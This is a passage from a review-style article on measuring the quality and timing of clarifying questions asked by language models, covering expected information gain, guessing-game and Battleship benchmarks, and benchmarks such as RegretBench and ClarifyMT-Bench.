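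Their alternative uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that checks a model's probabilities against cases with known answers. For these cases, the researchers use 100 partial games and record the probability the model gave the true animal in each. They then set a threshold that this probability passes in, say, 90% of the games. In a new game, every animal whose probability is above the threshold goes into a "prediction set", which is large when the model is unsure. The method picks the question expected to leave the smallest set.

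Suppose the model gives the true animal a probability of at least 4% in 90 of the 100 cases. If six animals meet that threshold now and three are likely to meet it after the next answer, the question would roughly halve the possibilities, whether or not 4% is a sensible figure.

The size of the set gives only an upper limit on entropy, through a theorem by Correia and colleagues (2024). With 20 animals, 100 test cases and a 90% target, the limit is still about 1.04 bits when only one animal is in the set. The method therefore ranks questions only roughly and does not measure their EIG. The 90% figure is also an average over many conversations of the same length and may not hold for a particular one.

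When the answerer replied in full sentences, Llama identified 83% of the animals with this method and 65% with ordinary entropy, after about ten questions each. With yes-or-no replies, the figures were 37% and 31%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. On the MediQ cases, Chan and colleagues found that the method outperformed entropy in internal medicine and paediatrics but not in neurology. They had only 36 neurology cases to set the threshold with, and the sets contained the right answer less often than intended.

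This approach improves the probabilities, but it still needs a list of possible answers and a supply of similar cases whose answers are known. MediQ gives the doctor four options and bases the available questions on facts in each patient's record, so every question has an answer. A company with thousands of past support calls could perhaps meet these conditions, but an assistant that receives an unusual request could not.

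### Two measures for a game without a list

GuessingGame (Hutson et al.) measures information gain without asking the model for a probability for each object. In a game, the asker might say, "What material is it made of?" and the answerer might reply, "It's shiny and metallic."

One of their measures tracks beliefs about concepts. A separate model reads the question and reply and lists up to five concepts, each with a score from −1 to 1 for how strongly the reply supports it. Here it might give metal 0.9, steel 0.7 and aluminum 0.6. The program multiplies each listed concept's weight by e raised to its score, treating the weight of a new concept as 1, and then rescales all the weights to add up to 1. If plastic and wood were the only concepts before the reply and had equal weights, metal now has 34%, steel 28%, aluminum 25%, and plastic and wood 7% each. The gain is the Kullback-Leibler divergence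 between the new weights and the old ones.

The other measure uses ConceptNet, a large database of everyday facts, such as "a knife is sharp". The program finds the concepts closest in meaning to the reply, such as "metal", and keeps only the objects that ConceptNet links to at least one of them. If the reply reduces the remaining objects from 1,000 to 125, the gain is log₂(1,000/125), or 3 bits.

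Over 858 games, both measures predicted how quickly the asker found the object. A one-standard-deviation increase in gain was associated with games that were 43% shorter on the belief measure and 19% shorter on the ConceptNet measure. Hutson and colleagues then applied the belief measure to 160 games played by two of the paper's authors and two volunteers. Average gain per question correlated with game length at −0.95 for the authors and −0.90 for the volunteers, compared with −0.63 for the language model.

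These correlations are strong, but averaging may explain part of the pattern. The program starts each game with no concepts, so the first reply always brings a large change. That change is averaged over three turns in a three-question game but over twenty in a twenty-question game, so short games would have a higher average gain even if everybody's questions were equally good.

The published formula also gives any concept that has not come up before a prior probability of one in a trillion. In the metal example, this produces a gain of about 32 bits. If metal, steel and aluminum had already been on the list, with the same weight as plastic and wood, the same reply would have produced a gain of only 0.09 bits. The measure therefore depends largely on how many new concepts a reply introduces, which may well be a useful sign of progress but is very different from the amount of uncertainty removed.

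The researchers chose the settings based on how well gain predicted game length in a sample of 40 games. One setting determines how readily the program drops weak concepts. At the chosen cutoff of 35%, the correlation between gain and game length was −0.78, but at 65% it was +0.45, which would mean higher gains go with longer games. The human games are better evidence because the researchers didn't use them to choose the settings.

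Neither measure is an expected gain, because both are computed from the actual reply. Both also reward changes in the wrong direction. If the answerer mistakenly says that a metal object is wooden, the beliefs move just as far as they would after a correct reply. If a later reply corrects the mistake, they may move far again, and the asker gets two high scores for reaching the beliefs that one correct reply would have produced. ConceptNet also has gaps. If it doesn't link the hidden object to metal, the program removes the right answer from the list and counts the removal as a gain.

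### How a model's mistakes enter the score

*Asking More Informative Questions for Grounded Retrieval* (Keh, Chiu and Fried, 2023) describes an early example, in which a model asked questions to identify which of several photographs a person had in mind. A second model predicted the answer for each photograph, but it answered confidently even when the question made no sense for that photograph. For example, it would name a food when asked what the dog was eating, even if the photograph had no dog in it.

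Suppose only one of four photographs shows a dog. If the second model invents a different food for each photograph, "What is the dog eating?" appears to identify the photograph and has an EIG of 2 bits. The question can actually only separate the photograph with the dog from the other three, which is worth 0.81 bits. A scorer with a poor forecaster can therefore prefer a question because of its flaw, which here is the assumption that every photograph shows a dog.

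Keh and colleagues fixed this by first checking whether each photograph contained the things the question mentioned, and by allowing "No Answer" as a reply. When models played each other with ten similar photographs, these changes shortened the average game from 2.74 to 2.46 turns and raised accuracy from 81% to 83%. With ten unrelated photographs, they made games slightly longer. The "pass" in MT-InfoSeek has much the same purpose.

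Huang and colleagues checked their answering models unusually thoroughly:

- When a model answered the same question three times, all three answers agreed in 92% to 96% of cases.
- Two other models agreed with Qwen3-30B, the model that usually answers for the candidates, on 93% and 94% of 545 questions.
- A person who labelled 300 questions without seeing the models' answers agreed with Qwen3-30B on 91% to 93% of them and with GPT-5.4 on 96%.
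- GPT-5-mini was right in 99.9% of 1,669 turns for which two stronger models agreed on a definite yes or no.

The last figure leaves out the unclear cases, where most of the disagreements arose, so it is less reassuring than it looks. For example, when the target was a Christmas tree and the question was whether it was a living thing, Qwen3-30B answered no, while the person and the other two models declined to answer.

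The checks also concern the replies about the hidden target. To compute EIG for a single question, the scorer needs an answer for every candidate, 405 in all, and mistakes about the other candidates also change the result. The test in which a person chose between pairs of questions gives some indirect evidence about the answers for those other candidates.

Agreement between models can even hide an error. Qwen3-30B and GPT-5-mini both said that a T-Rex is not a living thing. If one of them answers the asker's questions and the other scores the game, the T-Rex keeps a high probability and the calculation does not reveal the error, although the asker may have stopped considering animals.

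A true reply can also mislead. Hutson and colleagues give the example of an object that a person can barely hold. The answerer truthfully says it fits in the hands, so the asker starts looking for something small. Hutson and colleagues' measure depends on how the separate model interprets such replies, and they did not compare the measure's scores with human judgements.

### What would show that an estimate is sound

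The most direct test of the method is to compare its estimates with the exact EIG of each question in a game with a fixed list of possible targets and agreed answers. The method would still have to produce its own hypotheses and forecasts. Success in finding the target is weaker evidence that the estimates are accurate, because a rough ranking of questions may be enough for that.

Evaluators can also compare forecasts with actual replies. Replies that a model gives a 70% probability should occur about 70% of the time. Over many games, the average EIG should also match the average realised gain. If a method predicts an average gain of 0.8 bits but the realised average is 0.3, there is a problem with its hypotheses or its forecasts, even if it ranks questions well.

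In a benchmark, the researcher knows the target and can check whether the asker's beliefs are moving towards it. Suppose an asker starts with eight equally likely animals and ends up 90% sure of the wrong one, with the rest of the probability shared equally among the others. Entropy has fallen by 2.25 bits, which would count as a large information gain, even though the probability of the true animal has dropped from 12.5% to 1.4%, a loss of 3.1 bits on a logarithmic scale. If the beliefs are well calibrated, the average fall in entropy will equal the average rise in the logarithm of the target's probability. A researcher could therefore use a gap between the two averages to detect confident mistakes, which score well when only the change in belief is measured.

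Finally, a method should rank askers in the same order under reasonable changes to the candidate pool, the scoring model and the settings. The belief measure in GuessingGame is sensitive to its settings, since a different cutoff can reverse its relationship with game length.

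## Do more informative questions lead to better results?

In a guessing game, an asker that removes more uncertainty with each question should find the target sooner. As expected, GuessingGame found that an extra standard deviation of information gain was associated with 43% shorter games. In other experiments, though, much better questions barely improved the result, or a model collected nearly all the information it needed and still lost.

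A gap like this can have several causes. The asker may fail to use the answers, like a player who learns that the animal has four legs and then guesses penguin. The information may be irrelevant to the goal, as when the assistant booking a flight asked about the purpose of the trip. Or the score may overstate how informative the questions were. To tell these causes apart, an experiment has to change one part of the process and leave the rest alone.

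### Battleship with a partner

Grand and colleagues designed Collaborative Battleship, a game with four ships hidden on a board of 64 squares. The asker sees only the squares it has fired at, while the answerer sees the whole board. On each turn the asker either fires or asks a yes-or-no question, which helps only if it leads to better shots. The asker gets at most 40 shots and 15 questions per game.

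Forty-two people played 126 games in pairs on 18 boards, taking turns in the two roles. Each hit added 20 cents to a player's bonus, and each miss took off 10. Pairs who asked more questions generally played better (a correlation of 0.68), though this may be because careful players tend to both ask more questions and play better.

The main measure is the targeting score, which is twice the number of hits divided by the sum of the number of shots and the number of ship squares. A player who sinks all the ships, which cover 14 squares, in 28 shots scores (2 × 14) / (28 + 14), or 0.67.

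The ships can be arranged in about a billion ways, too many to check every question against all of them. Grand and colleagues therefore run each question, translated into a program, on a sample of boards that fit the shots so far. If the program returns yes on 30% of them, and one reply in ten is wrong, the question has an expected information gain (EIG) of 0.46 bits. After the reply, boards that agree with it keep 90% of their weight and the others keep 10%.

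Three models then played as askers, with 54 games for each way of playing. GPT-5 answered their questions in every game. It had correctly answered 94% of the questions from the human games, so wrong answers explain little of the results that follow.

In one version, the model proposed up to ten questions and a program picked the one with the highest EIG. This raised Llama-4-Scout's average from 0.242 to 0.469 bits per question, an increase of 0.227 where the ceiling is 0.531. GPT-4o's average rose from 0.296 to 0.476. Redundant questions almost disappeared, falling from 18.5% to 0.2% of Llama's questions and from 14.6% to 1.2% of GPT-4o's. (People asked redundant questions 2.8% of the time, and GPT-5 0.2%.)

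The targeting scores barely rose, by 0.026 for Llama and 0.021 for GPT-4o. With the selected questions, Llama scored only 0.393. People scored 0.615, although their own questions had an average EIG of just 0.351 bits.

### Acting on the answers

In another version, the model wrote its own questions, but a program chose where to fire. The program picked the square most likely to hold a ship according to the weighted sample of boards, which reflected every answer so far. The table shows the targeting scores.

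| Model | Model alone | Selected questions | Computed shots | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.367 | 0.393 | 0.685 | 0.741 |
| GPT-4o | 0.450 | 0.471 | 0.727 | 0.753 |
| GPT-5 | 0.716 | 0.698 | 0.708 | 0.722 |

Computed shots helped the two weaker models more than ten times as much as selected questions did. Neither clearly helped GPT-5, and Grand and colleagues suggest that it may already be doing something similar when it reasons.

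Most of Llama's rise from 0.367 to 0.685 could have come from better shooting rather than from better use of the answers. A program that asked no questions, and fired at the square most likely to be a hit given only its earlier hits and misses, scored 0.614. The human players scored no higher than this program, even though they had the answers to about eight questions per game.

The program without questions is a better baseline for judging how much the answers helped. With computed shots, Llama's own questions added 0.071 to the score, and the selected questions added 0.127. Multiplying the average EIG by the number of questions gives about 3.8 bits per game for Llama's own questions and 6.7 for the selected ones. The selected questions therefore provided 75% more information and 79% more benefit. For GPT-4o, they provided 38% more information and 23% more benefit. These are small differences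 between averages, so the exact proportions are unreliable, but they suggest that more informative questions improve results when the answers are used properly.

Adding a rule for when to ask brought Llama's score to 0.764. It then beat people on 82% of matched boards, compared with 8% when it played alone.

The approach also worked in *Guess Who?*, where the asker identifies a character from features such as age and facial hair. Using selected questions and computed guesses together raised Llama's success rate from 30% to 72% and GPT-4o's from 62% to 90%. The test didn't separate the two changes, so it doesn't show which of them mattered.

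### One finished dialogue, several guessers

In the twenty questions games in MT-InfoSeek, the asker has no list of candidates and no program to help it. Huang and colleagues ran the games with two answerers. The table covers the 111 everyday targets and shows each asker's normalised EIG (the average share of the remaining entropy that a question is expected to remove) next to its success rate.

| Asker | Normalised EIG, GPT-5-mini answering | Targets named | Normalised EIG, Qwen3-30B answering | Targets named |
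|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.156 | 17% | 0.178 | 21% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.156 | 23% | 0.169 | 21% |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.167 | 28% | 0.154 | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.177 | 48% | 0.168 | 46% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.203 | 42% | 0.225 | 40% |
| GPT-5 | 0.205 | 54% | 0.211 | 40% |

Models that asked more informative questions tended to name more targets. Across the six models, the correlation is about 0.87 when GPT-5-mini answers but only 0.45 when Qwen3-30B does. Six models are too few to draw firm conclusions from either figure. There are also clear exceptions, such as Gemini 3 Flash, which named more targets than GPT-5-mini with both answerers although its questions were less informative.

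Wrong replies from the answerer don't explain the asker's failures. An audit of 111 games with GPT-5-mini as the answerer found no identifiable mistake in its replies in 110 of them, but the asker failed in 72% of the games.

Some failures happen because models use the answers poorly. When Huang and colleagues gave several models the same finished dialogue, the stronger ones named the target more reliably.

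This test best isolates whether a model can use the answers, since the information is identical and the result doesn't depend on shooting or other skills. It still requires general knowledge, because a model has to know which animals lay eggs to use the fact that this one does. It also covers only the final guess. In a real game, an asker that misunderstands an early reply will ask worse questions afterwards, which will lower its average EIG. A low EIG can therefore be partly due to poor use of the answers.

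The questions also contributed to the failures. Remaining uncertainty fell quickly at first and then levelled off, because the models were better at ruling out broad groups than at separating the last few similar candidates. Even GPT-5's dialogues usually ended with more than one plausible target.

### Nearly all the information and hardly any wins

*Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?* (Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira, 2026) tested models on a game in which they had up to 30 turns to identify one of the world's 40 most populous cities by asking questions. One copy of Qwen3-8B answered the questions, and another removed the cities that each answer ruled out from the list of candidates. The information gain was the resulting drop in entropy, which started at log₂ 40, or 5.32 bits, because all 40 cities were equally likely.

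Each asker played 120 games. In the games below, it saw only the conversation, not the list.

| Asker | Step-by-step reasoning | Games won | Average turns | Gain per turn | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | no | 8% | 29.6 | 0.17 | 4.95 |
| Qwen3-8B | yes | 94% | 15.8 | 0.41 | 5.32 |
| Qwen3-30B | no | 10% | 29.1 | 0.14 | 3.81 |
| Qwen3-30B | yes | 93% | 14.9 | 0.42 | 5.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | no | 81% | 18.7 | 0.35 | 5.21 |

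Reasoning before each question made a large difference. The comparison is cleanest for Qwen3-8B because it is a single model with reasoning switched on or off. The two versions of Qwen3-30B were trained separately, so they may differ in other ways.

Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B collected 93% of the available information but won 8% of its games. An average of 0.37 bits of uncertainty remained at the end. A game that ends with two possible cities has 1 bit left, and one with more cities has more, so at most 37% of the games can have ended with two or more. At least 63% therefore ended with one possible city. Since the model won only 8%, more than half of all its games must have been losses with one possible city left.

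That single city was on a list of 40 that the asker couldn't see, and the asker had to work out for itself what the answers implied. Suppose Lagos is the only Nigerian city on the list. Once the asker learns that the target is in Nigeria, the score shows no remaining uncertainty, but the asker still has to consider Kano and Abuja. So the score overstates what the asker knows and has deduced.

The asker also had to name the city to win, and its instructions told it to "Avoid questions that reveal the specific target". A model that took this literally could keep asking about regions until its turns ran out. The instruction can't be the whole explanation, because the same model won 94% of its games under the same instruction when it reasoned first, and Llama-3.1-8B won 81% without reasoning.

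Pedrozo and colleagues also ran the games with the current list of possible cities shown to the asker. Qwen3-8B without reasoning then won 77% of them, although its total gain was slightly lower, at 4.80 bits. Total gain was therefore a very poor guide to success. But the list both identifies the possible cities and saves the asker the work of ruling others out, so the experiment doesn't show which kind of help the model had needed.

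Gain per turn was more informative than total gain here, though it is largely another measure of how quickly the asker won. A higher gain per turn also didn't always mean more wins. A version of Llama-3.1-8B with extra training on word games gained more per turn than the original model (0.40 bits vs. 0.35) but won fewer of its games (78% vs. 81%).

Pedrozo and colleagues extracted the questions that each reasoning model considered before choosing one. When the list was hidden, Qwen3-8B considered nearly ten questions per turn. The one it asked gained 0.41 bits on average, while the best one it considered would have gained 0.94. Part of this gap is luck that the model could not have foreseen, because these are realised gains, which are larger when a guess happens to be right. When the list was visible, the best question Qwen3-30B considered would have gained 1.40 bits on average, more than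 the maximum EIG of a yes-or-no question, which is 1 bit.

### Information that doesn't serve the goal

In twenty questions, any question that narrows down the target is useful, but in other tasks a question can be informative without helping with the task. At the start of a Battleship game, "Is the red ship longer than the green one?" can remove a good deal of uncertainty about the board, so it scores well on EIG computed over whole boards, even though the answer gives no clue about where to fire.

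*Which Questions Improve Learning the Most?* tests whether this kind of mismatch matters for learning. In its method, QUEST, a model writes a question about each section of a textbook chapter, and another model answers from general knowledge. A simulated learner studies only these questions and answers, then takes the exam from the end of the chapter. The paper uses GPT-4o-mini for every role and takes its chapters from textbooks in microbiology, chemistry, economics, sociology and US history.

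The measured benefit of a question, which QUEST calls its utility, is the average of two differences:

- the exam score with only this question and its answer, minus the score with nothing to study
- the score with all the questions and answers, minus the score with this one left out

Suppose the learner scores 40 with nothing to study, 50 with one question, 70 with the full set and 66 with the full set minus that question. The question's utility is the average of the gain from adding it and the loss from removing it, (10 + 4)/2 = 7 points. The loss matters because questions overlap. If two questions bring out the same fact, either would help by itself, but removing one from the full set wouldn't lower the learner's score.

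Utility had almost no correlation with EIG (−0.02) and little with salience (0.10), which is a model's rating of how relevant a question is to the text. Its correlation with similarity to the exam questions was somewhat stronger, at 0.25. A model trained on high-utility questions wrote more useful ones. Learners who studied its questions averaged 55.1 on the exams, compared with 46.5 for the best other method and 23.9 for no study.

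It makes sense that salience is a weak guide, because a question can be central to the chapter and still have an answer the learner already knows. A surprising answer may concern something the exam never mentions. Even so, training a model to write questions like those in the exam wasn't enough, as it produced an average score of only 44.0.

The utility figures are noisy, which would weaken their correlation with any other measure. A chapter's exam has roughly 7 to 16 questions on average, depending on the subject, so one more correct answer adds about 6 to 14 points, and many study questions probably don't change the score at all. In sociology, the learner scored 61.2 without studying and 64.9 with the best set of questions, so there was very little benefit to measure.

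In a human study with a similar setup, simulated utility had a moderate positive correlation with how useful people found the questions. This is reassuring, although people may find a question useful without learning anything from it.

QUEST suggests that irrelevant information weakens the link between informative questions and better results, but it doesn't isolate that cause because the existing measures it compares differ in several ways. The comparison between the two versions of REVOIR comes closer to isolating it, since only the reward differed. The version rewarded for gaining information gave slightly worse answers than the other when its first answer was final.

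### When the score is wrong

The way QUEST computes EIG is another reason to be cautious about the near-zero correlation it reports. It takes the entropy of a language model's probabilities for the next token, before and after showing the model the first token of the correct answer. That token is often an uninformative word such as "The". The calculation therefore reflects how predictable the wording of an answer is more than what a student knows of microbiology. A score computed over the facts in the chapter might have predicted the exam results better.

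A careful calculation can still go wrong if it relies on a language model to interpret the question. In an example from Grand and colleagues, the program for the question "any parts of an undiscovered boat in Row e?" checks the fifth column of the board instead of the fifth row. Either the translation failed or the paper pairs the question with the wrong program. On an empty board, the mistake wouldn't change the EIG, since the fifth row and the fifth column are equally likely to contain a ship. After the reply, though, the program would reduce the weight of the wrong boards.

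To isolate this cause, an experiment must change only the score. Choudhury and colleagues did this by removing the subtraction from BED-LLM's formula. The faulty score led to different questions, and the models identified fewer targets.

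## Is deciding when to ask part of asking well?

Suppose a user asks for a morning flight to London and the assistant replies, "Do you prefer the morning or the evening?" The question is clear and polite, but the user has already answered it. Another assistant gets a request that doesn't specify a time and books the evening flight without asking. Researchers disagree about whether a measure of question quality should cover these two faults.

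Some evaluations score each question by itself, as Zhao and colleagues do for relevance and QuestBench does for its single question. One argument for this is that the right time to ask depends on how much a question bothers the user and how much harm a wrong guess does, both of which vary by product. A question that separates the user's possible meanings does so in any product.

Ta and colleagues, by contrast, argue that an assistant has to decide whether to ask, what to ask and when to stop, and that a plausible question is no use if the user's meaning is already clear.

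A score for single questions can catch the first fault but not the second, because an unasked question leaves nothing to score.

### Recognising ambiguity without asking

*Knowing but Not Showing* tested ten models, none newer than GPT-4.1, on 1,000 factual questions from the AmbigQA dataset. Annotators had marked 575 as ambiguous and 425 as clear. In one test, the models judged whether each question was ambiguous. In another, they had to answer the same questions, and a model judge noted whether each reply included a clarifying question.

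| Model | Called ambiguous questions ambiguous | Called clear questions ambiguous | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 2.8% |

Nine of the ten models recognised more than half of the ambiguous questions, but none asked about more than 4.9% of them. Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made most of them ask even less, although a passage can't show which meaning the user had in mind.

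The models were worse at recognizing ambiguous questions than the paper's title suggests, because they also called many clear questions ambiguous. Qwen2.5-14B could hardly tell the two kinds apart. The models may have asked so rarely partly because their instructions told them to answer.

Newer models still rarely ask. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 asked questions in response to 10.8% of the vaguest requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 8.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 3.6%. An instruction that encouraged questions mostly made Qwen3.5-27B ask more about everything. Its rate rose from 2.0% to 47.2% on the vaguest requests and from 1.6% to 42.8% on complete ones. Training that rewarded useful questions worked much better, with rates of 91.2% on the vaguest requests and 5.2% on complete ones.

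### Asking again or answering

*ClarifyMT-Bench* tests the same choice later in a conversation. The user makes an unclear request, gets a clarifying question and replies in one of six ways. If the reply is precise, or the user refuses to say more, the model should answer. If the reply is vague, off-topic, contradictory or false, the model should ask again. The benchmark calls answering too soon "under-clarifying" and asking needlessly "over-clarifying".

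The table shows how often six of the ten models made the right choice at this point.

| Model | After a precise reply | After a refusal | After the other four kinds | Average over all six kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70% | 39% | 88% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37% | 36% | 94% | 75% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 94% | 60% | 74% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49% | 15% | 93% | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 41% | 81% | 72% |
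| Qwen-2.5-7B | 97% | 73% | 45% | 58% |

The average doesn't show whether a model asks too often or too rarely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen-2.5-72B have almost the same average, but Claude asked again after 63% of the precise replies and Qwen after only 6%. The average also favors models that ask a lot. Asking is right for four of the six kinds of reply, so a program that always asked would score 67%, higher than two of the ten models.

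The benchmark paper concludes that models tend to answer too soon, and increasingly so as a conversation goes on. Its results support the first claim for the opening request, where the models answered without asking in 11% to 47% of cases. But after the user's reply, eight of the ten models were wrong more often when they should have answered than when they should have asked.

The evidence that accuracy declines over the conversation is also doubtful. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, appears to fall from 53% correct on the first turn to 38% on the second. But the second-turn figure seems to count a second choice as right only if the first was right too. For all ten models, it is within a point of the first-turn accuracy multiplied by the accuracy reported separately for the second choice. Llama's second choices alone were right 71% of the time.

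Models that chose well between asking and answering also tended to write better questions, which is one reason to treat question quality and timing as a single ability. Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose questions scored highest, was the most accurate on the first turn, while DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-8B, whose questions scored poorly, were the least accurate. But this could just mean that stronger models do most things better.

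### Training one skill without the other

Experiments that change one skill at a time are more informative than comparisons between models. Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, trained only the decision of when to ask and when to answer. In their test, a shopper refers to an item, such as a jacket, that could be any of several in the shop. At each turn, one model writes a possible question and a possible answer, and a small added component chooses between them. Training changes only this component, not the model that writes the questions.

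A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and each question loses 0.1, so a question is worth asking if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 5 percentage points. About two thirds of the test cases need no question. The trained component chose the ideal number of questions more consistently than two standard methods that also retrain the question writer, so better timing can evidently help even when the wording doesn't improve.

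*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) found a less complete separation between deciding when to ask and asking well. It measures selectivity, the share of ambiguous requests a model asks about minus the share of clear ones. The instruction given to Qwen3.5-27B produced a selectivity of about 4 points, and training produced 86. The method uses one reward for asking at the right time and another for the information a question brings. Without the information reward, selectivity stayed about the same, but the answers after clarification got worse. Without the timing reward, the model asked about far fewer ambiguous requests, and roughly twice as many of its questions failed. In some of the failures, it answered its own question before the user could reply.

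### Scoring a whole conversation by its regret

Ta and colleagues built RegretBench to evaluate all these decisions together. Each test begins with an ambiguous request, such as "Where is Fort Amsterdam located?" Several forts have that name, and the benchmark secretly picks one as the user's intent, with each equally likely. It also has a list of variables, such as the country, that distinguish the intents.

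The model never sees these lists and can word its questions freely. If it asks, "Which country do you mean?", the benchmark matches the question to the country variable, and a simulated user replies. A question that matches no variable, such as "Why do you want to know?", reveals nothing and brings a penalty. The model can ask up to five times before it has to answer.

The reward for a conversation is

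R = U − C − P

where U is 1 for the right intent and 0 otherwise, C is the cost of the model's tokens, and P is the sum of the penalties. The benchmark then runs a reference planner, a program that picks its questions from the list of variables under the same costs and limits. The model's regret is

regret = R(planner) − R(model)

Some requests leave more to gain from asking than others, so the benchmark also divides the regret by what the planner gains over the best immediate answer:

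normalised regret = regret / (R(planner) − R(immediate answer))

Suppose answering immediately earns 0.2 on average, the planner earns 0.9 and the model earns 0.55. The model's regret is 0.9 − 0.55 = 0.35, and its normalised regret is 0.35 / (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.5, so it achieved half of the possible improvement. A normalised regret of 0 means the model did as well as the planner, 1 means it did no better than answering immediately, and more than 1 means it did worse than answering immediately.

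The table shows three of the models tested with cooperative users.

| Model | Right intent | Questions asked | Token cost | Penalties | Reward | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.9% | 1.4 | 0.140 | 0.041 | 0.659 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.3% | 1.2 | 0.113 | 0.021 | 0.658 | 0.58 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.5% | 2.1 | 0.219 | 0.137 | 0.439 | 0.97 |

GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout found the right intent equally often, but their normalised regrets are 0.58 and 0.97. By this measure, Llama 4 Scout did hardly better than it would have by answering immediately. It asked almost twice as many questions as GPT-4.1, and the extra tokens and extra penalties each account for about half of the difference in reward.

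Regret also shows how well a model copes with difficult users. Qwen 3.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick both had a normalised regret of about 0.75 with cooperative users. It rose to 0.96 for Qwen and 0.79 for Llama with vague users, and to 1.00 and 0.85 with users who contradicted themselves. Both models asked more questions when the replies were poor, but Qwen's success rate still fell by 4 percentage points, while Llama's fell by less than 1.

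### Who sets the price of a question?

Regret is open to the same objection as the value of information, because it depends on the researchers' choices of token price, penalty sizes and planner strategy. How much these choices matter depends on which models are compared. GPT-4.1 would beat Llama 4 Scout at almost any token price, because it is equally accurate and has lower token costs and penalties. But Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4.1 are tied on reward only at the chosen price. If their behavior stayed the same, Gemini would lead by 0.013 at half that price, and GPT-4.1 would lead by 0.026 at twice that price.

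The token cost also includes text unrelated to asking. K2-V2 asked almost no questions, but its token cost was 0.178, well above GPT-4.1's 0.113. A wordy model can therefore have high regret even if it asks at exactly the right times.

Some penalties are for things the asker can't control, such as a contradictory reply from the user. The planner deals with the same kind of user, which should partly correct for this. But the planner knows every possible intent from the start, so a model's regret is partly due to facts the model wasn't given.

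Ta and colleagues reply that regret measures the loss against one strategy within the benchmark, not the distance from the best possible conversation. They accept that other uses may need different prices, that extra confirmation may be worthwhile when mistakes are serious, and that the benchmark may sometimes mark a useful question as irrelevant. Their defence is reasonable, especially since they publish the success rates, costs and penalties separately, but it would be stronger if they had recalculated the ranking at several prices, as the tests of REVOIR did.

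RegretBench keeps only requests that a reader can see are ambiguous and whose answer depends on what the user meant. It can therefore catch a model that keeps asking after the meaning is clear, but not one that questions users whose requests were clear from the start. No penalty per question can fix this limitation, because it comes from the choice of requests.

### The same question can be worth more to one model than to another

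*CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares what happens when an agent asks a particular question with what happens when it carries on as it normally would. Both versions start from the same point in the conversation, with the same hidden user goal. The difference in the average result is the question's value to that agent.

The value of asking depends on what the agent does with the answer. Suppose two agents must each guess whether a hidden number is 0 or 1, and both ask for it at the same point and in the same words. The agent that uses the answer raises its chance of being right from 1/2 to 1. The other ignores the answer and gains nothing, so it had no reason to ask.

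CLEAT trains an agent and a program that predicts these values, and updates the predictions as the agent improves. When the researchers stopped updating the predictions during training, average scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 percentage points across six tests, though some drops were smaller than the variation between runs.

The experiments also show why an asking rate isn't enough. On IN3, a set of vague and complete instructions, methods that asked about a similar share of the vague instructions differed considerably in how often they correctly judged whether to ask. This is possible because judging correctly also means not asking about the complete instructions. Suppose 70 of 100 instructions are vague and two agents each ask questions about 60 of them. If one agent also asks about 3 of the 30 complete instructions and the other about 18, the first is right in 87 cases and the second in 72.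 The agent trained with CLEAT asked about 85.6% of the vague instructions and judged 84% of all instructions correctly, up from 66% before training.

Tang and colleagues argue that whether a request counts as ambiguous should also depend on the model. They distinguish world ambiguity, which covers every valid answer to a request, from model ambiguity, which covers only the valid answers a particular model can give. Under their rule, a model should ask when it can give two or more valid answers, answer when it can give one, and decline when it can give none. A model that knows only the 2016 version of *The Jungle Book* should therefore name Scarlett Johansson without asking which film the user means.

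One way to find out which answers a model can give to a question is to have it list possible answers, write a more specific version of the question for each, and then answer those versions. An answer counts if the model reliably gives it again. Several earlier methods for detecting ambiguity did little better than chance at predicting whether a model had more than one such answer.

This could excuse some of the models' failures to ask in *Knowing but Not Showing*, but not all of them. The 575 ambiguous questions had 2,460 specific versions, about 4.3 each. GPT-4.1 answered 55% of these correctly, or about 2.4 per ambiguous question, so it could often give more than one correct answer, yet it almost never asked for clarification. Qwen2.5-7B answered only 0.8 correctly on average, so by this rule it often had no reason to ask.

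The rule fairly tests whether a model acts on what it knows, but it is less helpful to users. Someone who means the 1967 film gets a wrong answer whether or not the model has heard of it. A model may also know that both films exist without knowing who voiced the snake in one of them. It should still ask, but Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their definition leaves this case out.

### Scores to report separately

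Timing and question quality are separate enough for a benchmark to measure each of them, even if stronger models tend to be better at both. One combined score would hide which of the two needs work. A benchmark could satisfy both sides by reporting these scores:

| Score | Fault it reveals |
|---|---|
| Share of unclear requests the model asks about | Guessing instead of asking |
| Share of clear requests the model asks about | Asking needlessly |
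| Quality of its questions when every model has to ask at the same point | Asking about the wrong thing, or asking badly |
| Share of conversations in which it stops before it has enough information | Stopping too early |
| Number of questions it asks after it has enough information | Stopping too late |
| Final success, with the numbers of questions and tokens listed separately | Failing to use the answers, or taking too much of the user's time |

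The third score needs a common starting point because models choose when to ask. If one model asks only about the easiest requests and another also asks about hard ones, their average question quality isn't comparable. Zhang and colleagues measure the information a model recovers per turn only in conversations where it chose to ask. Before training, Qwen3.5-27B asked questions for about 5 of the 250 vaguest requests.

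Stopping too late and stopping too soon need separate scores. Children in the alien planet game tended to keep asking for too long, while some models in MT-InfoSeek stopped too soon. An asker that does both can have a normal average number of questions because the two errors offset each other.

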